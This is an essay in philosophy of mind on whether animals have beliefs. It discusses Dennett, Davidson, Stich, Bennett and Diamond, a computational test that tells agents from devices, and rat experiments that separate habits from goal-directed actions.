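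In *Black box inference* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed an empirical test, which doesn't depend on counting, for comparing a model that has intervening variables with one that has none. Andrews describes an experiment of this kind that Sober later designed for chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can steal food from a competitor through an opaque tunnel or a transparent one, and through a quiet trapdoor or a noisy one. Earlier experiments had offered the two choices separately, and the chimpanzees mostly chose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor.

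Two unrelated habits would explain these results. The animal may have learned that it gets food when nothing is noisy, and also when it is out of the competitor's line of sight. Sober proposed giving the same animal both tasks close together. If it thinks "the competitor will notice me" in both, then making the stealthy choice in one task should make it more likely to do so in the other. If it has two separate habits, the tunnels and trapdoors in front of it account for its choices, and knowing one choice doesn't help an observer predict the other. Philosophers of science say that the stimuli then "screen off" the two responses from each other.

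To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that half the time a chimpanzee is thinking about whether the competitor will notice, and then makes the stealthy choice nine times out of ten in each task. The rest of the time it chooses at random. It will pick the quiet trapdoor 76 per cent of the time after picking the opaque tunnel, but only 57 per cent of the time after picking the transparent one. If it instead had two separate habits of the same overall strength, it would pick the quiet trapdoor 70 per cent of the time after either choice of tunnel.

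Andrews objected that an animal could connect the two tasks without thinking about minds. It might have a concept of detection, in the sense in which litmus paper detects acid. It could remember getting food when it was hidden behind a rock and when it suppressed its food call, group these as occasions when others didn't detect it, and choose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor for that reason. Its behavior would show the same correlation. The correlation could also have a more ordinary cause, such as an animal being more alert on some occasions than on others. Sober's experiment might therefore show that some common state affects both tasks without showing what that state represents.

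This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether chimpanzees understand minds, but a less serious one for Diamond's account. Either concept would let the chimpanzee apply what it learned in one task to the other.

### Short descriptions and their mistakes

Dennett's account requires only a pattern in the behaviour, not one inner state behind it. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he wrote that data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item, even if nobody has found the shorter description.

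He illustrated this with six figures that look like damaged bar codes. Each has 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row starts from the same design, ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, which makes five black squares with white gaps between them. Dennett then added a different amount of noise to the figures, from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. (Two of them had the same amount.)

Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. A shorter method is to state the design and list the exceptions. The table shows approximately how many bits the exceptions take under the best possible code. I calculated these numbers with a standard formula from information theory; they are not from Dennett's paper, and they exclude the small, fixed number of bits needed to state the design.

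| Share of dots that break the design | Number of dots | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 |

By this standard, the pattern is still real when a quarter of the dots break it. When half of them do, using the pattern no longer shortens the description of the dots, because each dot is as likely to break the pattern as to fit it.

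An observer can also leave out the list of exceptions, which gives her a very short description that is wrong about, say, one dot in ten. Whether she should accept these mistakes depends on what she needs to know and how much work a more exact description would take. Dennett thought people make this kind of trade when they take the intentional stance, predicting one another from a few beliefs and desires and accepting that they will sometimes be wrong.

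The predictions are also imprecise, but an observer can link them in long chains. Dennett imagined a US secretary of state who announces that he is a paid agent of the KGB. We can predict that the president will meet the cabinet and suspend him during an investigation, reporters will write about it, editorial writers will comment on the reports, and readers will write letters about the editorials. We can't predict the exact words anyone will say, but nobody could get even these predictions from any practical extension of physics or biology.

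Bennett used the example of an animal escaping from a predator to show that different descriptions also go wrong in different ways. A physiologist with perfect knowledge of the animal's brain could predict each movement of its limbs as it climbs a tree. A physiologist with slightly imperfect knowledge could predict that it will approach the tree and move roughly like a climber, but not that it will hold on tightly enough to get away. An observer who relies on beliefs and desires may not know whether the animal will climb, swim or lie still, but she can predict that it will do something that improves its chances of escape. Bennett thought neither kind of prediction was better, since they answer different questions.

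Belief talk is brief, however, only if the same beliefs and desires explain many acts. Suppose someone says that an animal climbed a tree because it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire at the top, and then invents another belief and desire for the next thing it does. Bennett pointed out that this procedure can explain any behaviour but cannot predict what the animal will do. He proposed that observers assume an animal's basic desires change slowly, or change only with observable causes such as a meal, and look for regular connections between what it senses and what it believes. They can then predict the animal's next act from its surroundings.

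### A test for agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison of descriptions into a calculation. They called something a device if an observer describes it by rules that connect its inputs to its outputs, and an agent if she describes it by a goal that it pursues. Their formula gives the probability that it is an agent, on the evidence of its behaviour:

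P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>)

*M*<sub>agent</sub> is the probability that a weighted collection of agent models assigns to the observed outputs, given the inputs. *M*<sub>device</sub> is the corresponding probability for a weighted collection of device models. The formula is Bayes' rule for an observer who initially considers the two kinds of description equally likely.

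They tried it on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device model is a table that gives the triangle's next move for every combination of its last move and what is in the next cell (a wall, an empty space or one of the four balloons). There are 24 combinations with four possible moves for each, so there are about 280 trillion such tables. Each agent model has one of the balloons as its goal. It usually takes the best step towards that balloon, but sometimes makes a mistake.

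When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the device models had a loss of 18.16 and the agent models a loss of 11.31. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a smaller loss means a better prediction. The difference of 6.85 makes the odds about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

A loss is also the length of a description, which connects this test to "Real Patterns". Dividing the two losses by 0.693 gives their lengths in bits, which are 26 for the device description and 16 for the agent description. The next table gives these lengths for three other runs and compares them with a bare list of moves, which takes two bits per step.

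| What the triangle did | Bare list | Device models | Agent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 50 bits | 26 bits | 54 bits |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 132 bits | 121 bits | 104 bits |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 200 bits | 204 bits | 208 bits |

The triangle that ran in circles is clearly a device, since a few reactions describe its behaviour and no goal does. In the blue balloon case, the agent description does better even though the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed. So a system can be far from perfectly rational and still be easier to predict as an agent, which supports Dennett's reply to Stich. The random triangle's behaviour has no pattern, so neither description is shorter than the bare list. The formula still gives a 92 per cent probability that this triangle is a device, because it allows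 only two options, device or agent.

In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The test favoured the device description over saying that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, because a simple reaction covers the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues placed the thermostat "on the knife edge", since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They contrasted it with a neural network from the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well by reacting to the position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, but its goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. A system can therefore be purely reactive inside and still be a very good candidate for the intentional stance.

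The result depends on which agents the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon but, before reaching it, turned towards the green one. When the observer considered only agents that never change their goal, the agent description took 133 bits and the device description 93, so the triangle looked like a device. When the observer also considered agents that sometimes switch goals, the agent description took only 44 bits. Every switch makes the description longer, so a triangle that needed a new goal at each step would not count as an agent.

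How much an observer gains by describing something as an agent also depends on the observer's computing power. With unlimited computing power, an observer could describe any agent as a device by including a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. This would lengthen the description only by the fixed length of that program. For such an observer, as for Nozick's Martians, describing an agent as a device is therefore never much harder than describing it as an agent. For this reason, Orseau and colleagues also considered weighting descriptions in a way that accounts for the time needed to compute them.

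The test is more useful for Dennett's account than for Diamond's. It measures how much an observer gains by treating something as rational, but the triangle does only one kind of thing, so watching more trips to the magenta balloon wouldn't show us how widely it could use what it knows. The experiments also concerned goals more than beliefs, since the agent models assumed that the triangle knew the layout of the grid. A test for beliefs would have to include models in which the triangle is wrong about where the walls are, and check whether they predict its detours better.

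### Why should the predictions hold in new situations?

The triangle also shows a limit of the intentional stance. In the simulator, an experimenter could make it follow any sequence of moves. If it was following a fixed sequence when it went to the magenta balloon, it would have walked into a new wall across its path, whereas an agent that wanted the balloon would have gone round. The odds of 940 to 1 came from a comparison of goals with reactions to the next cell, which didn't include fixed sequences.

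The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more general version of this problem in response to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. People who worry about advanced AI often argue that a deployed system could behave in a new and disastrous way because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" just means something whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts, then we have only been able to test those predictions in situations that did not involve human extinction. Shah asked why we should expect them to remain reliable in one that does. He thought the argument needed other support, such as evidence about how the system works inside, trends in the behaviour of earlier systems, or what kinds of solution its training tends to produce.

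A defender of the stance replied that we can require an intentional description to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations too. Finding such a description will probably require assumptions about the system's design and training. These assumptions would explain why the stance works for that system, but the stance would still be the account of what we mean by an agent.

The reply is a reasonable defence of Dennett's definition, but accepting it means granting most of what Shah asked for. If being an agent includes being predictable in situations nobody has seen, then past success in predicting something isn't enough to establish that it is an agent. Dennett himself distinguished having a good strategy from knowing why it works. He said that if astrology predicted what some people did, we would want to know why, and astrologers might have no idea. For human beings, we have a very long record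 of successful prediction in varied situations and some understanding of how evolution and learning produced creatures that pursue their interests, but we may have neither for a new kind of machine.

The propensity view defines belief by what happens across contexts, so it seems better suited to prediction. But an observer can establish that a system has the propensity only from contexts already seen, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the propensity will carry over to new ones.

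An observer may learn little about how a system works from its successes in familiar contexts. Suppose a system responds correctly in ten contexts it has often met before. It may have one state that serves all ten, or it may have learned ten separate rules. Both hypotheses predict the ten successes, so the successes don't favour either one.

An unfamiliar context can help an observer tell whether a system has one general state or separate rules. Suppose a system with one general state would respond correctly there nine times out of ten, and a system with separate rules only one time in four, by luck. A single success then multiplies the odds in favour of the general state by 3.6, and successes in three unrelated new contexts multiply them by about 47. A failure divides them by 7.5. This method works only if the observer knows which contexts are new to the system, which can be hard to find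 out for an animal with a long history or a language model trained on an enormous amount of text.

The intentional stance also lets an observer predict behaviour that nobody has yet studied. Suppose she has watched a dog bury a bone and wants to know whether it will guard the spot after a large meal. She can predict at once that it will, because the bone will still be worth having tomorrow and a rational dog would guard it. If Diamond is right that dogs guard the place only when they are hungry, her prediction will be wrong, and she will have to conclude that the dog is less rational than she assumed or cares only about its present hunger. Someone who holds the propensity view cannot make a prediction until he knows how dogs behave when they are hungry and when they are full. His prediction is less likely to be wrong, but only because it is based on observations of other dogs.

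Ben keeps driving towards the closed bridge, and an observer can predict his behaviour better by asking how widely he uses the information that it is closed. The intentional stance predicts that he will take the other route. When he doesn't, she could keep the stance and blame habit, but she would then have no reason to doubt that he will leave home earlier or remember the dry cleaning. If she instead suspects that he uses the information in little of what he does, she will correctly expect him to forget those things too.

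## Whether using information in any context requires language

Diamond thinks people can use information so much more widely than dogs because people have language. This is a claim about how minds work, not part of his definition of belief, and it could turn out to be false. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued from what a belief is to a stronger conclusion, that a creature without language has no beliefs.

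### Diamond's argument from shared words

In *The propositional character of belief*, Diamond argues that people can use information in new contexts because they can represent it abstractly, and that a shared language gives them this ability.

Diamond takes the problem of abstraction from Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a child has heard people call twenty different things bones. Those examples don't settle whether the word also covers a fossil or a plastic toy, and any rule she gives herself will contain other words that raise the same question. Diamond thinks she decides by roughly sensing how other people would apply the word and adjusting her use to match. He credits the "wisdom of crowds" with finding the most useful ways of dividing things into categories.

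The essay supports some steps of this argument much better than others:

| Step | Support in the essay |
|---|---|
| People use information in indefinitely many contexts, and dogs use it in few | Everyday examples, such as the person without paper and the dog that neglects its bone |
| Language allows people to put old information to new uses | None, though hardly anyone would deny it |
| Using information in new contexts requires abstract representation | None |
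| People keep their abstractions in order by sensing how others use words | An argument, based on Kripke |
| Only language can represent information in a way that lets it enter any context | None |

Sensing how others use words would explain why two people have much the same concept of a bone, but not how either of them can use the information that there is a bone under the tree in different tasks. A dog might sort bones from other things in a way that no other dog did, and still use that information to dig under the tree, guard the place and lead rivals away from it.

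Diamond also weakens his own case. Wittgenstein is famous for arguing that nobody could have a private language, one that only its speaker could understand. Diamond replies that this argument would rule out public languages too, because nothing determines how a whole society must apply a word to a new case. He thinks that perception already has a propositional structure, and that a shared language only gives people a standard for correcting their private ones. But if perception supplies propositions without words, why couldn't an animal that sees a bone go under a tree use that proposition in many ways? (Diamond cites Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* on this point, although Burge distinguished perception from propositional thought.)

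Diamond considers whether animals might have full-fledged beliefs about concrete things and lack only abstract ones. He rejects this because he thinks language is the only available means of representing information for use in indefinitely varied contexts, which is the claim in dispute.

### The cat in the maple tree

Philosophers had argued about dogs and language long before Diamond. In "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972), Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

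Malcolm accepted this description, but he distinguished thinking that something is so from having the thought that it is so. He held that the dog does the first, and that only creatures with language do the second. Davidson rejected this halfway position. In "Rational Animals" (1982; summarised on the blog Notes from the Wired), he used Malcolm's story to ask what exactly the dog is supposed to think. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? We could ask a person, but nothing the dog does seems to answer the question.

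Davidson also held that nobody can have a belief about trees without many other beliefs about them. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, quotes a similar passage from "Thought and Talk" (1975), in which Davidson asks whether some of the ancients really believed that the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cool bodies that circle a hot star, and Davidson wondered whether we can be certain that someone who believes none of this is thinking about the earth.

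These are reasons to think that beliefs come in groups, but not that the groups must involve language. The dog seems to register a good deal about trees, for example that they stay where they are, that cats can climb them and that the dog itself can't.

Davidson's main argument is different. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, traces it through the concept of belief. It goes roughly like this:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes, such as hopes or desires, has beliefs.
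2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has language.
4. So a creature without language has no propositional attitudes.

Davidson supported the second premise with an example about surprise. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised only if I notice a contrast between what I believed and what I believe now. To notice it, I have to understand that a belief can be false. On the third premise, he thought people get the idea of objective truth, which holds whatever anyone thinks, by communicating with others about things they can all observe. He admitted he didn't know how to show that this was the only way to get it.

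The strength of the argument depends on what counts as having the concept of belief. In developmental psychology, it usually means understanding that someone else can believe something false. Most children under four fail the standard tests of this understanding, yet a three-year-old can surely believe that there is a biscuit in the tin. So a creature can have beliefs without having the concept in this demanding sense.

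Roskies points out in a section called *Davidson's Master Argument* that Davidson sometimes required only a grasp of objectivity. It is more plausible that every believer needs some grasp of the difference between how things are and how it took them to be, but less obvious that this requires language. A dog that digs in the old place, finds nothing and starts to search elsewhere seems to register that things are not as it expected. Davidson could reply that the dog changes what it is doing without thinking that it was wrong. That reply returns to the demanding sense of "concept of belief", in which the three-year-old doesn't have the concept either. Roskies concludes that all the premises are true only if "concept of belief" changes its meaning between them, and in that case the conclusion doesn't follow.

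She also finds it odd that Davidson should require speech, because he was an interpretationist like Dennett. He ascribed beliefs to make sense of behaviour, and he would not have denied them to a person who kept silent. Speech may be the best evidence of belief, but it needn't be the only evidence. A doctor takes a rash as a sign of Lyme disease, although a person can have either without the other.

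Davidson could resist this argument because he thought that rationality requires beliefs. If animals have no beliefs, then their apparently sensible behaviour isn't rational. Roskies instead infers beliefs from the sensible behaviour. We don't have to accept either way of reasoning, but hers starts from something we can observe.

### What a dog believes about its bone

Stich's argument depends less on language. In his example, a dog called Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then paws at the spot. We would naturally say Fido believes that a meaty bone is buried in the yard, but he has no idea what bones do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale, and a realistic plastic bone coated in flavoured soya protein would fool him. Nobody could explain the difference to him. We wouldn't credit a human this ignorant,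 and this incapable of learning better, with beliefs about bones. Stich thought the same was true of meat, yards and burying.

The philosopher David Armstrong had suggested that we use "bone" loosely, to mean whatever the dog's own concept applies to, and that animal psychologists may one day discover exactly what that is. Stich imagined that, after years of research, they have a complete list of the shapes, textures and chemical compounds that make Fido treat something as a bone. Even then, we couldn't say that Fido believes an object with all those properties is in front of him, because only someone who knew a lot of geometry and organic chemistry could believe that.

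Stich concluded that we can state what someone believes about a subject only if she shares a large part of our own beliefs about it. Fido could still have beliefs that we can't state. A scientist in the distant future might explain a theory so unlike ours that we couldn't state any of it, and it would be perverse to say that she had no beliefs. But if we can't say what a belief is, we can't say when it would be true, or whether it is rational to infer one such belief from another. Stich answered the question in his title with his young son's words: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He thought that the ordinary concept of belief doesn't settle whether states like Fido's are beliefs.

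Stich later changed his mind. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, he applies to animals his view that belief reports compare others with ourselves, and adds that how much similarity we need depends on the conversation. The sentence "Fido believes there is a squirrel in the oak" is true if we only want to explain why Fido is barking up the tree. It becomes false if someone asks whether he can tell squirrels from squirrel-scented machines. Stich invented the word "furrel" for everything that Fido treats as a squirrel, and saw no comfortable way to decide whether a dog chasing a furrel that isn't a squirrel is making a mistake.

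Language can help determine what a belief is about. Stich can't tell wallabies from other animals shaped roughly like kangaroos, but his belief that wallabies are marsupials is about wallabies, partly because he uses the word as other English speakers do. Fido has no language community whose usage could determine what his belief is about. This is a better argument for the importance of shared words than Diamond's, but it concerns what a belief is about, not how many ways its holder can use it.

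Stich's problem does threaten the propensity view in another way. If we can't say what information Fido has, it's unclear how we could tell whether he uses the same information when he digs as when he guards the spot. *Why believe in contentless beliefs?* defends the idea that the most basic beliefs, in people as well as animals, have no content. Diamond can't accept this, because he defines a belief as a readiness to use a particular piece of information.

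He would do better to follow *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), which recommends describing the content of an animal's belief without looking for a sentence that matches it. In Robert Stalnaker's theory, for example, a proposition is the set of possible situations in which it is true. The content of Fido's belief could then be the set of situations in which there is a furrel in the oak, including some in which the furrel is a machine. The psychologists' list would help us specify this set, and Fido wouldn't need to know any chemistry. We could then check whether Fido barks, waits and blocks the cat's escape in the same set of situations.

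### How Bennett reads beliefs without speech

The unity condition also gives us a practical way to find out what an animal believes without requiring a perfect translation. In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) takes the content of a belief from whatever unites the occasions for a behaviour. The animal with a single warning call believes that a predator is nearby if evidence of a predator is all that the occasions for the call have in common.

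He deliberately excluded speech from this method. We can recognise some noises as language, and know that a speaker means something by them, only because we can find out independently what the speaker thinks and wants. If that is right, Davidson had the dependence backwards, because interpreting speech depends on being able to read beliefs from other behaviour.

Bennett also described a case close to Diamond's problem. An animal can compare a group of four things with other groups but does nothing else that involves the number four. On one hypothesis, it has the concepts of one, two, three and "equally many", but not the concept of four. On another, it also has the concept of four, but something prevents it from using that concept outside these comparisons. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour. Bennett preferred the first because the second adds both a concept and an obstacle to using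 it. He would change his mind only if a wider theory of the animal's thinking gave some reason to believe in both the concept and the obstacle.

We can ask the same question about Diamond's dog. When it isn't hungry, it may lack information about the bone's importance, or it may have the information but be unable to use it. On the propensity view, the two cases differ in what the dog would do if the obstacle disappeared, but it isn't ready to use the information now in either case.

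Like Diamond, Bennett believed that language makes a large difference. *Thoughtful Brutes* (Bennett 1988) attributes this difference to how human speakers build new sentences from separate words. Vervet monkeys have three warning cries for three kinds of predator, but each cry is a complete message, with no parts that the monkeys could rearrange. A honeybee's dance can indicate a great many directions, because its angle varies with the angle between the food and the sun. But the bee can only choose a point along a continuous scale, as a person does by saying "ouch" more or less loudly.

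This gives Diamond an explanation that his appeal to shared words did not provide, since recombining separate ideas helps people use information in unfamiliar situations. But it also weakens his claim that language is necessary, because other kinds of representation might have parts that can be rearranged.

### Maps and islands

In "Thinking with Maps" (2007), the philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued that a creature could think in a map-like format that is systematic without being made of sentences. If a map has one marker for a bone and another for a ball, its user can move either marker to any place on the map. The same map can guide a search, a detour or a choice between two destinations. So a dog with a mental map of the garden could use its information about the bone in a range of ways, including new ones, without words.

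Camp acknowledged that maps have limits. An ordinary map has no simple way to show that the bone is either under the tree or in the kennel, that it is somewhere other than the pond, or that every dog on the street has buried one. Mapmakers can add symbols for some of these, but general statements are still awkward to show. Who owes whom a favour, or what will happen next winter, doesn't fit easily on a map of the garden either. Map-like thought would therefore allow flexible use of some kinds of information and not others. If Camp is right, Diamond needs to argue that maps can't do enough to support his claim that language is the only means, and he doesn't.

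In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley described another possibility between fixed reactions and fully general thought. An animal may have "islands of practical rationality", areas of life in which it acts for reasons although it can't apply the same reasoning elsewhere. She imagined a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C, works out that A dominates C, and uses this conclusion in pursuing several different goals. But if the monkey learns that tree A has more fruit than tree B, and B more than C, it can't work out that A has more than C. Hurley claimed only that evolution could have given a monkey the first ability without the second.

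Within the island, the monkey can choose different means to one goal and use one means for different goals. Hurley thought this flexibility, together with the possibility of making mistakes, was enough for the reasons to be the monkey's own. She did not require the monkey to have the concept of belief or to interpret anyone else. This directly challenges Davidson, although Hurley admitted she had no conclusive account of mistakes. We can't tell from a thermostat's behaviour whether it is pursuing one target badly or a different target well. Hurley suggested that a more complex system whose abilities evolved to serve some function can make real mistakes, because there is something it is supposed to do. She added that Kripke's puzzle about rules applies to people with language as much as to animals, so it is no reason to deny that animals in particular can make mistakes.

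Hurley was more sympathetic to the idea that language broadens thought. She allowed that language may be the basis of fully general reasoning, and she cited a chimpanzee that chose more sensibly between numerals than between dishes of sweets. But people don't reason equally well in every context. Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which to turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, since only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Hurley reports that 90 to 95 per cent of people got this wrong, including people with training in logic. People do well when a rule of the same form says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and the task is to look for cheats.

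According to Hurley, people have the general ability but don't always exercise it, and what they say gives us evidence of this. For example, someone who failed with the letters could follow an explanation of the answer and then apply it to other cards. That is a fair reason to treat people differently from the monkey. Without such evidence, we would be attributing to people the extra concept and the obstacle that Bennett refused to attribute to his counting animal.

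### Beliefs and opinions

In "How to Change Your Mind" (1978), Dennett distinguished two things that people ordinarily call belief. He used "opinion" for a commitment to the truth of a particular sentence, which he compared to a bet. Someone forms an opinion by considering a statement and deciding to accept it, which only creatures with language can do. Beliefs, in his narrower sense, are the states we ascribe in order to predict behaviour, and a dog can have those.

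Dennett thought that language makes people's attitudes look more precise than they are. Imagine that a customer orders baked beans and the waiter replies, "Yes sir. How many?" The customer had no number in mind, but if he has to name one, he will have a reason to want exactly that many. Dennett held that people face similar pressure to put their convictions into exact words, so he thought it misleading to model every belief on a believed sentence. If he is right, we should expect Stich to have trouble finding the right sentence for Fido, and that trouble is no reason to doubt that Fido has beliefs.

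The distinction also shows that being able to put a view into words isn't enough for using it widely. Daniel can repeat his opinion about low-wage workers in a seminar, write it down or draw conclusions from it, but his behaviour in the diner gives an observer reason to doubt that he has the corresponding belief in Dennett's sense. An opinion that someone can easily state in any conversation may have little influence on what they do elsewhere. Diamond accepts that people can be wrong about what they believe, so he can't treat the ability to say something as proof that the speaker is ready to use it everywhere.

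### Two theses about animals without language

Davidson held that a creature without language has no beliefs. Diamond's examples support the weaker thesis that a creature without language has narrower beliefs. Flexible behaviour alone would not have persuaded Davidson, however much of it there was, because he thought behaviour without speech could not amount to belief. This weaker thesis can be tested. If dogs use their information in fewer contexts than people do, they have narrower beliefs, and if this is because they can't speak, language explains the difference.

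"Narrower" could mean two things, however. The university notes *Donald Davidson* cite Wittgenstein's remark that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects him to beat it tomorrow. Here the lack of language limits which propositions the dog can believe. Diamond's point is about what the dog can do with a proposition it does believe. An animal could have one limit without the other. For example, it might have no beliefs about next week but still use its knowledge of where a bone is for every purpose it has. Diamond denies that animals have full-fledged beliefs even about concrete things, so evidence that they can't think about tomorrow doesn't support his view.

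The propensity view doesn't depend on Davidson's thesis, and adding that thesis would weaken it, because the dog could no longer be an intermediate case between the printer and the person. The view doesn't strictly depend on the weaker thesis either, since Diamond's definition refers to information, goals and contexts, but not to words. If an animal without language kept using what it knew in one unfamiliar context after another, Diamond would have to give up his claim about language, and by his own definition the animal would have full-fledged beliefs.

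## Experiments on how widely animals use what they know

Even if Diamond is right that a dog guards its buried bone only when it is hungry, this is weak evidence of a narrow belief, because a dog that has just eaten may not want the bone.

An animal might fail to act on something it has learned because it doesn't want what the information could help it get, or because it can't use the information outside the situation where it learned it. Experimenters can separate these explanations by distinguishing habits from goal-directed actions. A habit is a direct link between a situation and a movement. A goal-directed action depends on what the animal expects the action to bring and how much it wants that result now. A dog with only a habit of digging at a certain spot would dig there whether or not it was hungry, so a dog that digs there only when it is hungry may be using its information sensibly.

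Hunger could also strengthen all of an animal's habits by making it more active in general. The most informative experiments therefore change how much an animal wants one particular thing.

### Rats that had tasted salt before they needed it

In 1968, Krieckhaus and Wolf tested whether rats could use something they had learned while thirsty to meet a different need. The experimenters trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a lever for a drink (Spector, 2015, *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*). Three groups earned solutions of different sodium salts, and the others earned potassium chloride, calcium chloride or plain water. The experimenters then depleted all six groups of sodium, let them drink as much water as they liked, and returned them to the lever, which no longer delivered anything. Two more groups took the test without being depleted of sodium.

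| What the rats had earned while thirsty | Short of sodium at the test? | Pressing at the test |
|---|---|---|
| A sodium salt (three groups) | Yes | Two to three times as much as the groups in the next row |
| Potassium chloride, calcium chloride or water (three groups) | Yes | Low |
| Sodium chloride | No | Low |
| Water | No | Low |

If the rats had learned only to press whenever they saw the lever, it shouldn't have mattered which drink had relieved their thirst. They also couldn't have learned during the test that the lever was useful, because pressing it gave them no salt. They must have retained something about the sodium from a time when they didn't need it.

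In an earlier experiment that Spector describes, sodium-depleted rats drank salt solution eagerly within seconds of first tasting it. So rats probably have an innate desire for that taste when they need sodium, and the rats at the lever only had to remember where they had tasted it.

Later experimenters doubted that the rats had learned that pressing the lever produced sodium. They let rats earn one solution by pressing and gave them another for free. When the rats were short of sodium, the experimenters found no convincing evidence that rats that had earned sodium pressed more than rats that had received it for free. Perhaps a rat that needs salt becomes more active in any place where it has tasted salt, and does whatever it has learned to do there. The memory may also be short-lived, since in another experiment the difference between rats trained with sodium and rats trained with potassium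 disappeared when the experimenters waited eight days before the test.

*A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* describes a test without a lever. Rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. With no drinks present, sodium-deprived rats then preferred the compartment where they had drunk the salt solution, and normal rats preferred the one where they had drunk water. When the experimenters reversed which rats were deprived, the preferences reversed too, which a fixed habit of going to one compartment can't explain.

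On the propensity view, these rats used what they had learned about a place to meet a different need from the one they had when they learned it, which is more than Diamond's description of the dog would lead us to expect. But they put this information to only one new use, and an innate appetite for salt helped them. An observer who takes the intentional stance would predict the rats' choice of compartment from a desire for salt and a belief about where it was. She would be worse at predicting how much they pressed the lever. If she assumed that the rats knew whether pressing had produced the salt, she would expect those that had received it without having to press to press less.

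### Rats that stop working for a food that made them ill

The clearest evidence that rats know what an action brings comes from experiments in which they learn to dislike the food it brings. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats two foods. The rats earned one by pressing a lever and got the other whatever they did. The experimenters then taught one group to dislike the food it had earned, and a control group to dislike the free food. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, researchers most often create such a dislike by following the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. Finally, the experimenters let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food.

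The rats that disliked the food they had earned pressed less than the control group. If the pressing were only a habit, the groups would not have differed, because a link between the sight of a lever and a movement contains no information about which food will follow. The two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so the result can't be due to one group being more put off food. No food arrived during the test, so the rats weren't reacting to its taste.

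These rats apparently combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this food and that this food was now bad. This is a small example of how Stich thought beliefs combine. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a similar result. After limited training, the mice pressed less for a drink if they had just had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour than if they had filled up on another.

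But rats don't always adjust at once when their needs change. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (1992), Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson trained very thirsty rats to work for a sugary drink, then tested them when they were less thirsty. The rats worked less only if they had already tried the drink when less thirsty. Lopez and Paredes-Olay found that rats that became thirstier likewise worked harder only if they had already tasted the drink when they were that thirsty. In 1992, Balleine reported the same pattern for hunger.

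An observer who treats a rat as a rational agent will expect it to stop working for food once it is full. She will be wrong if the rat has never eaten that food on a full stomach. She can predict its behavior better by supposing that it has not yet learned that the food is less enjoyable on a full stomach. These rats make almost the opposite mistake to the one Diamond attributes to dogs, since they keep using their information about food when they no longer need food.

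Salt again seems to be an exception. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, on LessWrong, contrasts these findings with an experiment by Robinson and Berridge. Their rats learned to shrink from a lever that appeared just before an intensely salty solution entered their mouths. When the rats became short of sodium for the first time, they approached the lever at once, before tasting the solution again. So how readily a rat uses information in a new state depends partly on which need is involved.

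### Does long practice make an action a habit?

In 1982, Adams reported that rats lost their flexibility with practice. Rats rewarded for 100 lever presses pressed less once the food made them ill, but rats rewarded for 500 kept pressing. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) describes the same change and reports that rats with damage to one part of the frontal cortex ignored the food's value even after little training.

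This finding, on which textbook accounts of habit rely heavily, has not held up well. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review, notes that in many experiments actions did not become habits even after extensive training. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, trained rats for a long time on schedules that gave a reward after a certain number of presses. The rats' behavior seemed to become more goal-directed with practice. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it if they had just been drinking it. Some of the rats became more flexible over time and others less.

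One explanation for the mixed results was that habits form when working harder brings little extra reward. Extra work often brings little on interval schedules, which reward the first press after a certain time, however many presses the rat makes before then. But Garr, Bushra and colleagues varied how closely reward depended on effort on such schedules, and their rats remained goal-directed in every group.

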